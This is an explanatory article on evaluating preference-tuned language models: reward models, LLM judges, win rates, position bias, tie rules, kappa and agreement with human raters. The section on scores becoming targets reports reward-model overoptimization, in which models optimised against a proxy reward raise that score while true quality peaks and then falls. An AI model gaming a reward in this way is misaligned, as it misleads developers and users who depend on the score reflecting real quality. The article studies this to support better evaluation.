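# How preference-aligned models are evaluated in dialogue, summarisation and code

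## Preference-tuned models and three ways of scoring them

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons. Someone marks the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and training makes outputs of the preferred kind more likely. Developers usually do this after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. The model is called the *starting model* just before this stage and the *preference-tuned model* after it, and the gain from tuning is the difference between the two.

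Evaluators measure the gain from preference tuning differently in each domain. For dialogue, they count how often one model's replies are preferred to another's. For summaries, they combine word-overlap scores with ratings by people and by models. For code, they run the programs and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests for a problem.

### How the tuning works

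The raw material is a set of comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, two responses $y$ and $y'$, and a label for the winner. The annotator can be a person or another model. The usual assumption linking labels to quality is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward $r$ and only the difference in reward matters:

$$\Pr(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))/\beta}}$$

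Here $\beta$ sets how noisy the labels are. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, while a response whose reward is higher by $2\beta$ wins about 88% of the time.

One way to tune a model on the labels is to first train a *reward model*, a network that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Developers fit it so that its numbers reproduce the labels under the formula above. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards outputs with high numbers, normally with some limit on how far the model changes. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) write the task as maximising the expected reward while keeping the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence within a budget $K$. This divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from its original one. Direct methods skip the separate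 reward model and train the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. A reward model can also steer outputs without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward.

Neither the training loss nor the reward reliably shows whether a model's responses are improving. The loss of a direct method measures how well the model separates chosen from rejected responses in existing pairs, but not the quality of the new responses it generates for users. The reward in reinforcement learning does apply to new responses, but it is only the reward model's estimate of their quality, and training has pushed the model towards responses with high estimates. The reward's zero point is also arbitrary, since adding a constant to every reward changes no preference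 probability.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far the reward used in training can mislead. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained other reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then optimised language models against these proxies, both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept rising, so the training curve alone would have shown steady improvement. Aouad and colleagues note that later work found the same rise and fall in direct methods. Because the gold standard is itself a model, the experiment shows that the two scores diverge, and in what pattern, but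 gives no estimate of how soon the same thing would happen with human readers.

So evaluation has to use fresh outputs, on prompts outside the training data, and a score other than the one that training raised.

### One prompt from each domain

MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chat models, includes a request for a travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, followed by a request to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A few lines of code could check the letters, but not whether the post is any good. There is also no answer key, because good posts about Hawaii would have little wording in common. ROUGE is a family of scores that count the words or word sequences a text shares with a reference. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who wrote the question, therefore regard ROUGE as ineffective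 for such tasks.

The third method compares the model's output with one from a fixed *baseline* model. A person or a *judge* (a language model prompted to score or choose) decides which is better. The *win rate* is the share of prompts on which the evaluated model's output beats the baseline's, under a stated rule for ties.

A standard knowledge test is no substitute. In the same work, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 conversations raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, only from 35.2 to 37.3, but raised its average MT-Bench score from a GPT-4 judge from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. This was ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations, and the models are old, but the mismatch between the two gains is still relevant. Zheng and colleagues attribute the jump in the judge's score to a style that the judge prefers, which is a reason both to want that score and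 to be a little suspicious of it.

Suppose a prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of a news report about a bridge. The evaluator has the report and perhaps a *reference summary*, usually written by a person, such as "Mill Lane bridge will close for repairs from 3 March until June." One model writes "Mill Lane bridge will close for repairs from 3 May until June." Another writes "Repair work shuts the Mill Lane crossing for three months this spring." The first summary gets the month wrong but shares 11 of the reference's 12 words, while the second is correct and shares only three. Word overlap is easy to compute and reproducible, but here it gives the inaccurate summary the higher score. Unlike the Hawaii post, a summary has a source text, so a person or a judge can also check it for *faithfulness*, meaning whether the source supports everything in the summary.

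A computer can score code by running it, without relying on anyone's preferences. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or nothing if there is none. A program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last entry correctly gives 2 for the list 3, 1, 2, but it gives 5 for the list 5, 5, 4, where the right answer is 4. The evaluator needs *held-out tests*, which the model doesn't see in training or when answering. The result is only as reliable as those tests. If 3, 1, 2 were the only list tested, the faulty program would pass. Passing also doesn't show whether a colleague could read or maintain the code.

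### Agreement on single verdicts

A judge or metric that stands in for people can be checked by giving both the same items and comparing their verdicts. *Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is simple but easy to misread, because the agreement expected by chance depends on which verdicts are allowed. Two raters who choose at random agree on a third of items if ties count as a verdict and on half if they do not. Leaving out ties raised the agreement between GPT-4 and human experts on MT-Bench from 66% to 85%.

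*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each rater kept their own overall proportions of verdicts but handed them out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Suppose a person and a judge each check 100 summaries for faithfulness. Each passes 90 and fails 10, and they agree on 84. By chance, they would both pass a summary with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so $p_e$ = 0.82 and $\kappa$ = 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. If instead each passes 50 and fails 50, again with 84 agreements, then $p_e$ = 0.5 and $\kappa$ = 0.68. Agreement is 84% in both cases, but in the first the judge fails only 2 of the 10 summaries that the person fails.

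Lopsided labels can push kappa all the way to zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe this for RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be the better. A common way of loading the data puts the better response in position A every time. If every correct label is "A", then $p_o$ and $p_e$ both equal the share of items on which the judge answers "A", and kappa is zero for a superb judge and a terrible one alike. After they randomised the positions, the same benchmark gave kappas from 0.62 to 0.90. (Their remark elsewhere that balanced labels raise chance agreement has it backwards, as the example with the summaries shows.)

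Raw agreement and kappa also need to be calculated on the same items. Norman and colleagues report gaps of 34 to 41 percentage points between the two on MT-Bench, but their raw agreement excludes the items that people called ties, and their kappa appears to include them. Correcting a raw agreement of 0.85 for a chance level of one third gives a kappa of about 0.78, well above their best judge's 0.51. Much of the gap must therefore come from how ties are treated.

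When raters give scores instead of verdicts, many evaluators report correlation, which is a weaker requirement than agreement. A judge that scores every answer exactly one point higher than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. Of the 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, and only 27 of those also had a kappa in the range that people reach with each other.

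### Single outputs and whole models

Most evaluations exist to say which of two models is better, and a score can do that job well or badly almost independently of how it does on single outputs. Let $x_{ij}$ be the metric's score for model $i$ on prompt $j$, and $z_{ij}$ the human score for the same output. *System-level correlation* averages over the $M$ prompts first and then compares the models:

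$$r_{\text{system}} = \text{corr}_i\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j x_{ij},\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_j z_{ij}\right)$$

*Item-level correlation* compares single outputs. In the form common for summaries, which *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) calls summary-level, it asks whether the metric orders different models' summaries of the same document as people do. The evaluator computes a correlation for each document and averages:

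$$r_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \text{corr}_i\left(x_{ij},\ z_{ij}\right)$$

The usual correlation for rankings is Kendall's $\tau$. When there are no ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

A toy case with two models shows how much the levels can differ. People prefer model A's answer on 60% of prompts and model B's on the rest. Two judges compare the same answers.

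| | Matches people where they prefer A | Matches people where they prefer B | Raw agreement | Kappa | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | | | 60% |
| Judge with even errors | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.19 | 52% |
| Judge with a tilt towards B | 55% | 65% | 59% | 0.19 | 47% |

The judge with even errors is barely better than a coin flip on any one prompt. But over 2,500 prompts the standard error of its win rate is one percentage point, so a win rate of 52% puts A ahead in about 98 of 100 repetitions. Its errors cancel enough to rank the models correctly, but they shrink A's measured win rate from 60% to 52%. The tilted judge has practically the same raw agreement and the same kappa, yet it ranks the wrong model first, and adding prompts only makes that wrong ranking look more certain.

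Real judges show both patterns in the table. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models' replies. Two judges with kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30 ranked the nine models with a $\tau$ of 0.889, which means that 2 of the 36 pairs were reversed. Two others, with kappas of 0.20 and 0.22, reversed six pairs, and the last, with a kappa of 0.05, reversed 15. Humans clearly preferred one model in 23 of the pairs. The two best judges reliably reproduced that preference on 22 of these pairs with 25 verdicts; the other three failed on 6, 8 and 16 of them at every sample size tried, up to 100. These failures look more like tilt than noise. Each comparison has only one user's vote, which lowers every kappa, and $\tau$ is coarse with nine models.

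*References Matter* (2025) finds a similar split for summary metrics. Their scores correlate weakly or not at all with human ratings of single summaries, but the correlation is generally higher for whole systems on SummEval, a collection of human ratings of news summaries. How well a judge scores single items is also a poor guide to how well it ranks models. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) finds that ranking candidate judges by item-level quality gives a substantially different order from ranking them by system-level quality.

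A weakness of system-level correlation is that it is easy to get a high value from a set of models that differ widely. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on search engines, points out that adding more varied systems can inflate the figure even if the judge cannot separate the best ones. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) reports that published improvements on a standard news dataset averaged 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, the ROUGE variant that counts single words. Among pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, the metric's ranking had almost no correlation with the human one. Two versions of one model, before and after tuning or from neighbouring training runs, can easily be that close. In that case, a correlation computed over a leaderboard of unrelated models is weak evidence that the metric can rank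 the two versions correctly.

### When the score becomes the target

Every check described so far measures whether a score agrees with human opinion on a set of existing outputs. Preference tuning then changes the outputs, so the score may no longer agree with human opinion. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law applies to a judge's verdicts, word overlap and test suites, because each is a stand-in for a quality that nobody can compute directly.

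The mildest version needs nothing more than noise. Gao and colleagues consider a score $\hat{X} = X + Z$, true quality plus an independent error. With both normally distributed and centred on zero, the true quality to expect from an output with score $\hat{x}$ is

$$E[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Picking the highest-scoring output favours outputs that were scored too high by chance, as well as good ones. If quality and scoring error vary equally, on average half of the apparent gain is real. This can happen without any training, such as when an evaluator tries fifty versions of a model and reports the one with the best win rate.

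Under that formula true quality still goes up whenever the score does, only more slowly. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed needs some further cause, and a plausible one is that heavy optimisation reaches outputs so unusual that the score's link to quality no longer holds there. For best-of-n sampling, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold reward in their experiments followed

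$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants ($\beta$ has nothing to do with the label noise above). The peak lies at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

More preference data raises the peak gold reward, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. With noise-free labels, the best gold reward they could reach grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Across that range, the data increases by a factor of 500 and $\sqrt{\log M}$ by a factor of 1.4. For the smallest proxies, plain $\log M$ fits about as well, so slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

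A judge that agreed with people on last year's models, or a metric that agreed with them on the starting model's outputs, may not be reliable on outputs that training has shifted towards what it rewards. Evaluators should therefore check its scores against human judgements on both the starting and tuned models' outputs, and repeat the check when the training changes. If a score was also used as the training signal or to choose which version to release, it is almost certain to rise, and the rise is weak evidence of improvement until a different measure confirms it.

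## Running a dialogue win rate with a model as judge

To measure a dialogue win rate, the evaluator chooses prompts and a baseline, generates replies, and shows each pair of replies to a judge in both orders. The evaluator then decides how to count ties, averages the verdicts and calculates a confidence interval. The choices made at each step can change the win rate. In the worked example below, changing only the order of the replies moves it by 15 percentage points.

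### Prompts and a baseline

The prompts should resemble what the model's users will ask and should not appear in the training data. An evaluator can write a new set or use one of three well-known public sets, each with its own scoring procedure.

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote ten two-turn questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn instructions that represent what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AlpacaEval works.

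Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard by filtering 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena down to 500. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English text, and grouped the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for specialist knowledge. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six qualities and topics that averaged fewer than five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

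| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80, with two turns each | 805, single-turn | 500, single-turn |
| Original judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Baseline | None for scores; any model for pairs | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) |
| Judge's output | A score from 1 to 10, or a choice between two replies | The probability that the evaluated model's reply is better | A preference on a five-point scale |
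| Order of replies | Both orders, for pairs | Random | Both orders |
| Result | Mean of 160 scores, or a win rate | Mean probability | Win rate from a Bradley–Terry fit |

Filtering for hard prompts makes it easier to tell models apart. Li and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals for the scores of 20 leading models from early 2024. The intervals didn't overlap for 87% of model pairs on Arena-Hard, 83% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 23% on MT-Bench. But the filtering also narrows the range of tasks, since Arena-Hard consists mostly of technical problem-solving and has no follow-up questions.

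All three were still in use in 2026. Ayyagari (2026) chose them for *Pinned and Still Unstable* because they are prevalent in published work on post-training, the stage of development that includes preference tuning, though this is one researcher's judgement and not a count of papers. The judges were newer: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On MT-Bench, the average score for the same ten models ranged from 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6 to 9.58 with Gemini. An MT-Bench score therefore means little unless the evaluator names the judge, and a judge that averages 9.58 out of 10 can score a better model only slightly higher.

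AlpacaEval win rates can also measure different quantities. The original procedure takes a probability from the judge, so a reply that the judge favours with probability 0.7 adds 0.7 of a win. Ayyagari's judges answered "A", "B" or "tie", so the same reply would count as a full win.

The baseline should be about as strong as the evaluated model, because gains near either end of the win-rate scale look smaller than they are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each competitor a single strength, if tuning raises the win rate against a baseline from 50% to 55%, the tuned model should beat its starting model 55% of the time. If the baseline is weaker and the win rate rises from 85% to 90%, the tuned model should beat its starting model 61% of the time. A strong current model can score near the top of the scale against a baseline from 2023.

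### What the judge sees

Both models should answer with the same system prompt and length limit, and the evaluator should store the replies so that every judge sees the same text. The length limit needs to be generous because judges may differ in how they treat an unfinished answer. Ayyagari's limit of 2,048 tokens cut off some of the longer Arena-Hard answers.

Zheng and colleagues' pairwise prompt gives the judge the question and both replies under neutral names. It lists qualities to consider, including helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and requests a short explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format. For the second turn of an MT-Bench question, the judge needs both complete conversations in one prompt. When the researchers split the turns into separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes confused which model had written what. In one case, the user asked for a plan based on "your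 second example", and GPT-4 looked up the second example in the other model's answer and so marked down a correct reply.

A judge model will sometimes fail to give a verdict in the required format. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave a usable verdict in both orders on only 1,831 of 2,400 MT-Bench pairs. Ayyagari lost about 24% of Gemini's verdicts in a pilot, mostly because the judge reached its output limit first. Forcing the output into a fixed structure eliminated almost all of these losses. An evaluator who drops failed verdicts should report how many were dropped, because the failures may cluster on certain kinds of prompt.

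Maths questions need more than the ordinary judging prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions in both orders, making 20 trials, and counted a failure whenever it accepted a wrong answer as correct. With the ordinary prompt, it failed 14 times. One question asked for the total price of some books. GPT-4 correctly answered $280 when given the question alone, but as a judge it miscalculated the total as $295 and endorsed a reply that gave that figure.

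Telling the judge to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6, but GPT-4 still sometimes copied a mistake from the replies. *Reference-guided grading* worked better, leaving 3 failures. The judge first answers the question in a separate call, without seeing either reply, and the evaluator then pastes that answer into the judging prompt. This method can only work on problems the judge can solve, and ten questions are too few to give a precise failure rate.

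### Scores and grading scales

A judge can also score each reply separately. This takes fewer judgements when there are many models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But separate scores can miss small differences between two replies, and they depend on the scale used.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six judges score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. After rescaling, they measured agreement between the three sets of scores by intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only when the scores are identical. The judges averaged 0.94 on a test of sentence similarity but 0.74 on MT-Bench, where Mistral-7B had the lowest correlation, 0.48. Doubling a judge's score out of 5 therefore doesn't give the score it would have given out of 10.

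Across six benchmarks, the judges' average scores were closest to those of 12 graduate students on the 0–5 scale (0.85) and furthest from them on the 0–10 scale (0.81). On the 25 MT-Bench items, the 0–10 scale did better than the 0–5 scale (0.57 against 0.52), but with so few items the reversal may be due to chance. The result is a reason to use one scale throughout a comparison, but not a good reason to abandon MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

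### Position bias

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, so that the two answers would be similar, and showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, favoured whichever answer came first in 30%, and favoured whichever came second in 5%. GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in 46% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%.

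Their prompt told the judge to avoid position bias, but this warning seems to have had very little effect. With a shorter prompt that omitted both the warning and the request for an explanation, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 62.5% of cases, a difference of two questions out of 80.

Near-identical answers are the hardest to judge, and many of those pairs were probably ties. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 99% of cases when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but in 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, which was closer in quality. Consistency also varied by subject, with 86% on maths and coding, 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. A preference-tuned model and its starting model often write similar replies, so comparing them is likely to be closer to judging near-identical answers.

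Those judges are obsolete, but the problem persists in at least some newer ones. *Will the Judge Flip?* reports a swap test on 100 pairs with four small open models. The swap changed 19 verdicts from Qwen3-4B, 30 from Qwen3-8B, 43 from Llama-3.1-8B and 47 from Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-8B changed more verdicts than Qwen3-4B, so a larger judge isn't necessarily more consistent.

There is less evidence on stronger judges. In a pilot on 80 prompts, Ayyagari used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges and found that with each, the same model won overall in both response orders. However, the two models being compared came from different tiers, and the main experiments always showed the baseline first.

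Zheng and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with position bias. The cautious one is to judge every pair in both orders, count a win only if the same reply wins both times, and treat inconsistent results as ties. The other is to randomise the order and rely on the effects cancelling over many prompts. They also tried putting three example judgements in the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but made each call about four times as expensive and didn't improve GPT-4's agreement with people. With GPT-3.5, the examples moved the bias from the first position to the second.

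### From verdicts to a win rate

Suppose a judge compares a tuned model with a baseline on 100 prompts, in both orders.

| Outcome | Prompts | Tuned model shown first | Tuned model shown second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model wins in both orders | 45 | 45 wins | 45 wins |
| Tuned model loses in both orders | 30 | 0 wins | 0 wins |
| First reply wins in both orders | 20 | 20 wins | 0 wins |
| Second reply wins in both orders | 5 | 0 wins | 5 wins |
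| Win rate | | 65% | 50% |

The tuned model wins clearly when the judge always sees its response first, but only draws when the judge always sees it second. Its win rate averaged over the two orders is 57.5%.

The rule for ties matters almost as much. If the 25 inconsistent prompts count as ties worth half a win each, the win rate is again 57.5%. Leaving them out gives 45 wins from 75 prompts, or 60%. Counting them as ties worth nothing gives 45%. A win rate is hard to interpret without its tie rule, because the same verdicts can produce any of these figures. Half credit has the advantage that a model compared with itself scores 50%.

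Half credit also pulls the win rate towards 50%, especially when the judge is less consistent. This is reasonable if the inconsistent pairs are close in quality, but it understates the gap if the judge fails to detect a difference that people would see. Reporting the share of inconsistent pairs, here 25%, shows readers how large this effect could be.

### The interval

A set of prompts is a sample of what users might ask, and a different sample would give a different win rate. For a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts with no ties, the usual 95% interval is

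$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a win rate of 55%, the 95% confidence interval extends 3.4 points either way on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, 4.4 points on the 500 of Arena-Hard and about 11 points on the 80 of MT-Bench, where it runs from 44% to 66%. At least 380 or so prompts are needed for the interval around 55% to exclude 50%. Halving the width of any interval takes four times as many prompts.

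When prompts can score ½, the interval uses the standard deviation of the per-prompt scores instead of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In the example, 45 prompts score 1, 25 score ½ and 30 score 0. The standard deviation is 0.43 and the interval is 57.5% ± 8.4 points, which includes 50%. The evaluator who showed the tuned model first would have reported 65% ± 9.3 points and concluded that the tuned model was clearly better.

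The two verdicts on a prompt, one for each order, concern the same pair of replies, so the 200 verdicts in the example provide only 100 independent observations. A common mistake is to put $n = 200$ into the formula, which gives 57.5% ± 6.9 points and just excludes 50%. The two turns of an MT-Bench question should also count as one observation, for the same reason.

With 200 different prompts, each judged once in random order, a margin of error of ±6.9 points would be correct. So an evaluator with a fixed number of judge calls learns more from new prompts than from judging the old ones twice, if new prompts are easy to get. On a benchmark of fixed size, judging each prompt in both orders is better, and it also shows how often the judge is inconsistent.

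The *bootstrap* is easier for scores that are not simple averages, such as Arena-Hard's Bradley–Terry fit. The evaluator randomly draws as many prompts as the original set contains, with replacement, and recomputes the score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Neither method accounts for a judge that favours one of the models.

### Verdicts that change on repetition

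A judge may also change its verdict when it sees the same comparison again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers on each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task, at the default temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output). On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the task. These differing verdicts were concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median rate per task was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had a rate above 20% on 8 of the 29 tasks.

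Yagubyan interprets this as one verdict in seven changing on a re-run, but two single runs disagree more often than that. If 10% of verdicts on a task go against the majority, two runs will differ 18% of the time. Some of the changes are position bias, though, because the order of the answers was random in each repeat. There were also few tasks, and the answers were deliberately close in quality. At temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

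Ayyagari kept the order fixed, set the temperature to zero and ran each judge ten times on the full benchmarks. The chance that two runs disagreed on a comparison was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same prompts, and 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval. All the judges ran on a single cloud platform. The disagreements plausibly arise because the platform processes requests in batches whose composition changes, causing small rounding differences that change close verdicts, but the experiment didn't test this. The four small judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* changed no verdicts when the order stayed the same, but swapping it changed between 19 and 47. For judges like those, using a second call to swap the order is much more useful than repeating the same order.

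The effect of this noise on a win rate is small. With $R$ runs on each of $n$ prompts, the variance of the win rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ the variance between runs on one prompt. More runs shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both. If two runs disagree 4.9% of the time, as with Gemini, $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is at most 0.025. The total for a single run at a win rate near 50% is about 0.25. Removing the run-to-run noise completely would therefore narrow the interval by only about 5%.

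In Ayyagari's ranking of ten models on Arena-Hard, with Gemini as judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate. A perfectly repeatable judge would have left the same number unresolved. Repeating each judgement matters more when verdicts are used individually, for instance as training labels. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time.

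Changing the judge or its prompt can affect the result more than rerunning the same judge. Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority winner changed in 5 of 20 cases. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models with an expected winner. The expected model won in all ten of Gemini's runs for 12 pairs, but in every run of every judge for only 8. An evaluator should therefore settle on the judge and the prompt before seeing any results, and adding a second judge is a better use of money than running the first a tenth time.

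### Comparing with the starting model

To measure the gain from preference tuning, the evaluator runs the starting model with the same prompts, baseline and judge, and subtracts its win rate from the tuned model's. The interval for the gain should come from the per-prompt differences.

Suppose both models face the baseline on 500 prompts. Both win on 200 and both lose on 175. The tuned model alone wins on 75, and the starting model alone wins on 50. The win rates are 55% and 50%. If the evaluator treats them as coming from unrelated samples, the gain is 5 ± 6.2 points, a range that includes zero. A paired analysis instead scores each prompt +1 if only the tuned model wins, −1 if only the starting model wins, and 0 for the 375 prompts where they had the same result. Applying the usual formula to those scores gives 5 ± 4.4 points, so the gain is distinguishable from zero. A paired bootstrap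 also accounts for the pairing, by drawing the same prompts for both models in every repetition.

The evaluator can also use the starting model as the baseline. This takes half as many comparisons, and the judge directly compares responses from before and after tuning. But the result can't be compared with other models' published scores.

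## Checking the dialogue judge against people

A dialogue judge's win rate can differ from the one people would give, even if it has a narrow confidence interval and stays about the same when the order of the replies is swapped. To check this, the evaluator has people judge some of the same pairs of replies and compares their verdicts with the judge's. The measured agreement depends heavily on how ties are treated, the kind of conversation and how close the two models are in quality.

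### The MT-Bench agreement study

Checking the dialogue judge against people began with a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They collected answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions from six models and recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. Each person compared two anonymous answers, voting on the first turn and then on the second. They could call a tie but were told to do so sparingly. The model judges saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

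| First turn | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Claude-v1 and a person | 54% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| A person and the majority of people | 81% | 90% |

In the right-hand column, GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, which is the result people remember. On the second turn, that lead disappears when ties are counted: GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 67% of the time.

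Leaving out ties removes 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. The published percentages imply that the two agreed on only about a third of those 484. With the same judge and the same votes, agreement is 85% without ties and 66% with them. Random guessing would produce agreement of one half without ties and one third with them. Correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.70 without ties and about 0.49 with them.

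The right-hand column can be misleading because it leaves out ties. Claude-v1 was the least consistent judge in the swap test on near-identical answers, yet on non-tied votes it matched people as often as GPT-4 did. The scoring rule counts Claude's order-dependent verdicts as ties, and leaving out ties removes 52% of its comparisons, including these. An evaluator who reports agreement without ties should also report how many comparisons remain.

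The comparison with human agreement is also a little unfair to people. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that answers A agrees with two of the three people. A judge agrees with people most often by matching the most common vote on every question, so the last row of the table is the upper limit. GPT-4 comes within 5 points of it without ties and within 15 points with them. This limit is probably somewhat too high, because with few votes per question, each person's vote has a large effect on the majority.

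Agreement also depended on how closely matched the two models were. Excluding ties, it ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A tuned model and its starting model are usually close, so agreement when comparing them is likely to be nearer 70%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.40.

When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things they had missed, or they may have been persuaded by how fluent the explanation was. Either way, an evaluator should record people's votes before they see anything the judge wrote.

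### Newer judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues repeated the exercise in March and April 2026 with 21 judges from nine providers, and collected about 541,000 judgments. Besides MT-Bench and RewardBench, they used JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of replies on subjects including maths and coding. Each pair is labelled to show which reply is objectively correct.

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench | Kappa on RewardBench | MT-Bench verdicts changed by a swap |
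|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 18.9% |

All 21 judges score between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, while their JudgeBench scores range from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on all three benchmarks. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 score 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench, so the older MT-Bench shows almost none of the improvement across those releases.

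Many of the rank changes mean little. The judges ranked fifth to seventeenth on MT-Bench all have kappas between 0.43 and 0.47. With 2,391 comparisons, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.45 is roughly ±0.03, so their order is close to arbitrary. Llama's low score on JudgeBench is more meaningful. Its raw agreement is 66%, where guessing would give 50%, against 96% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the two differ by less than one point on MT-Bench.

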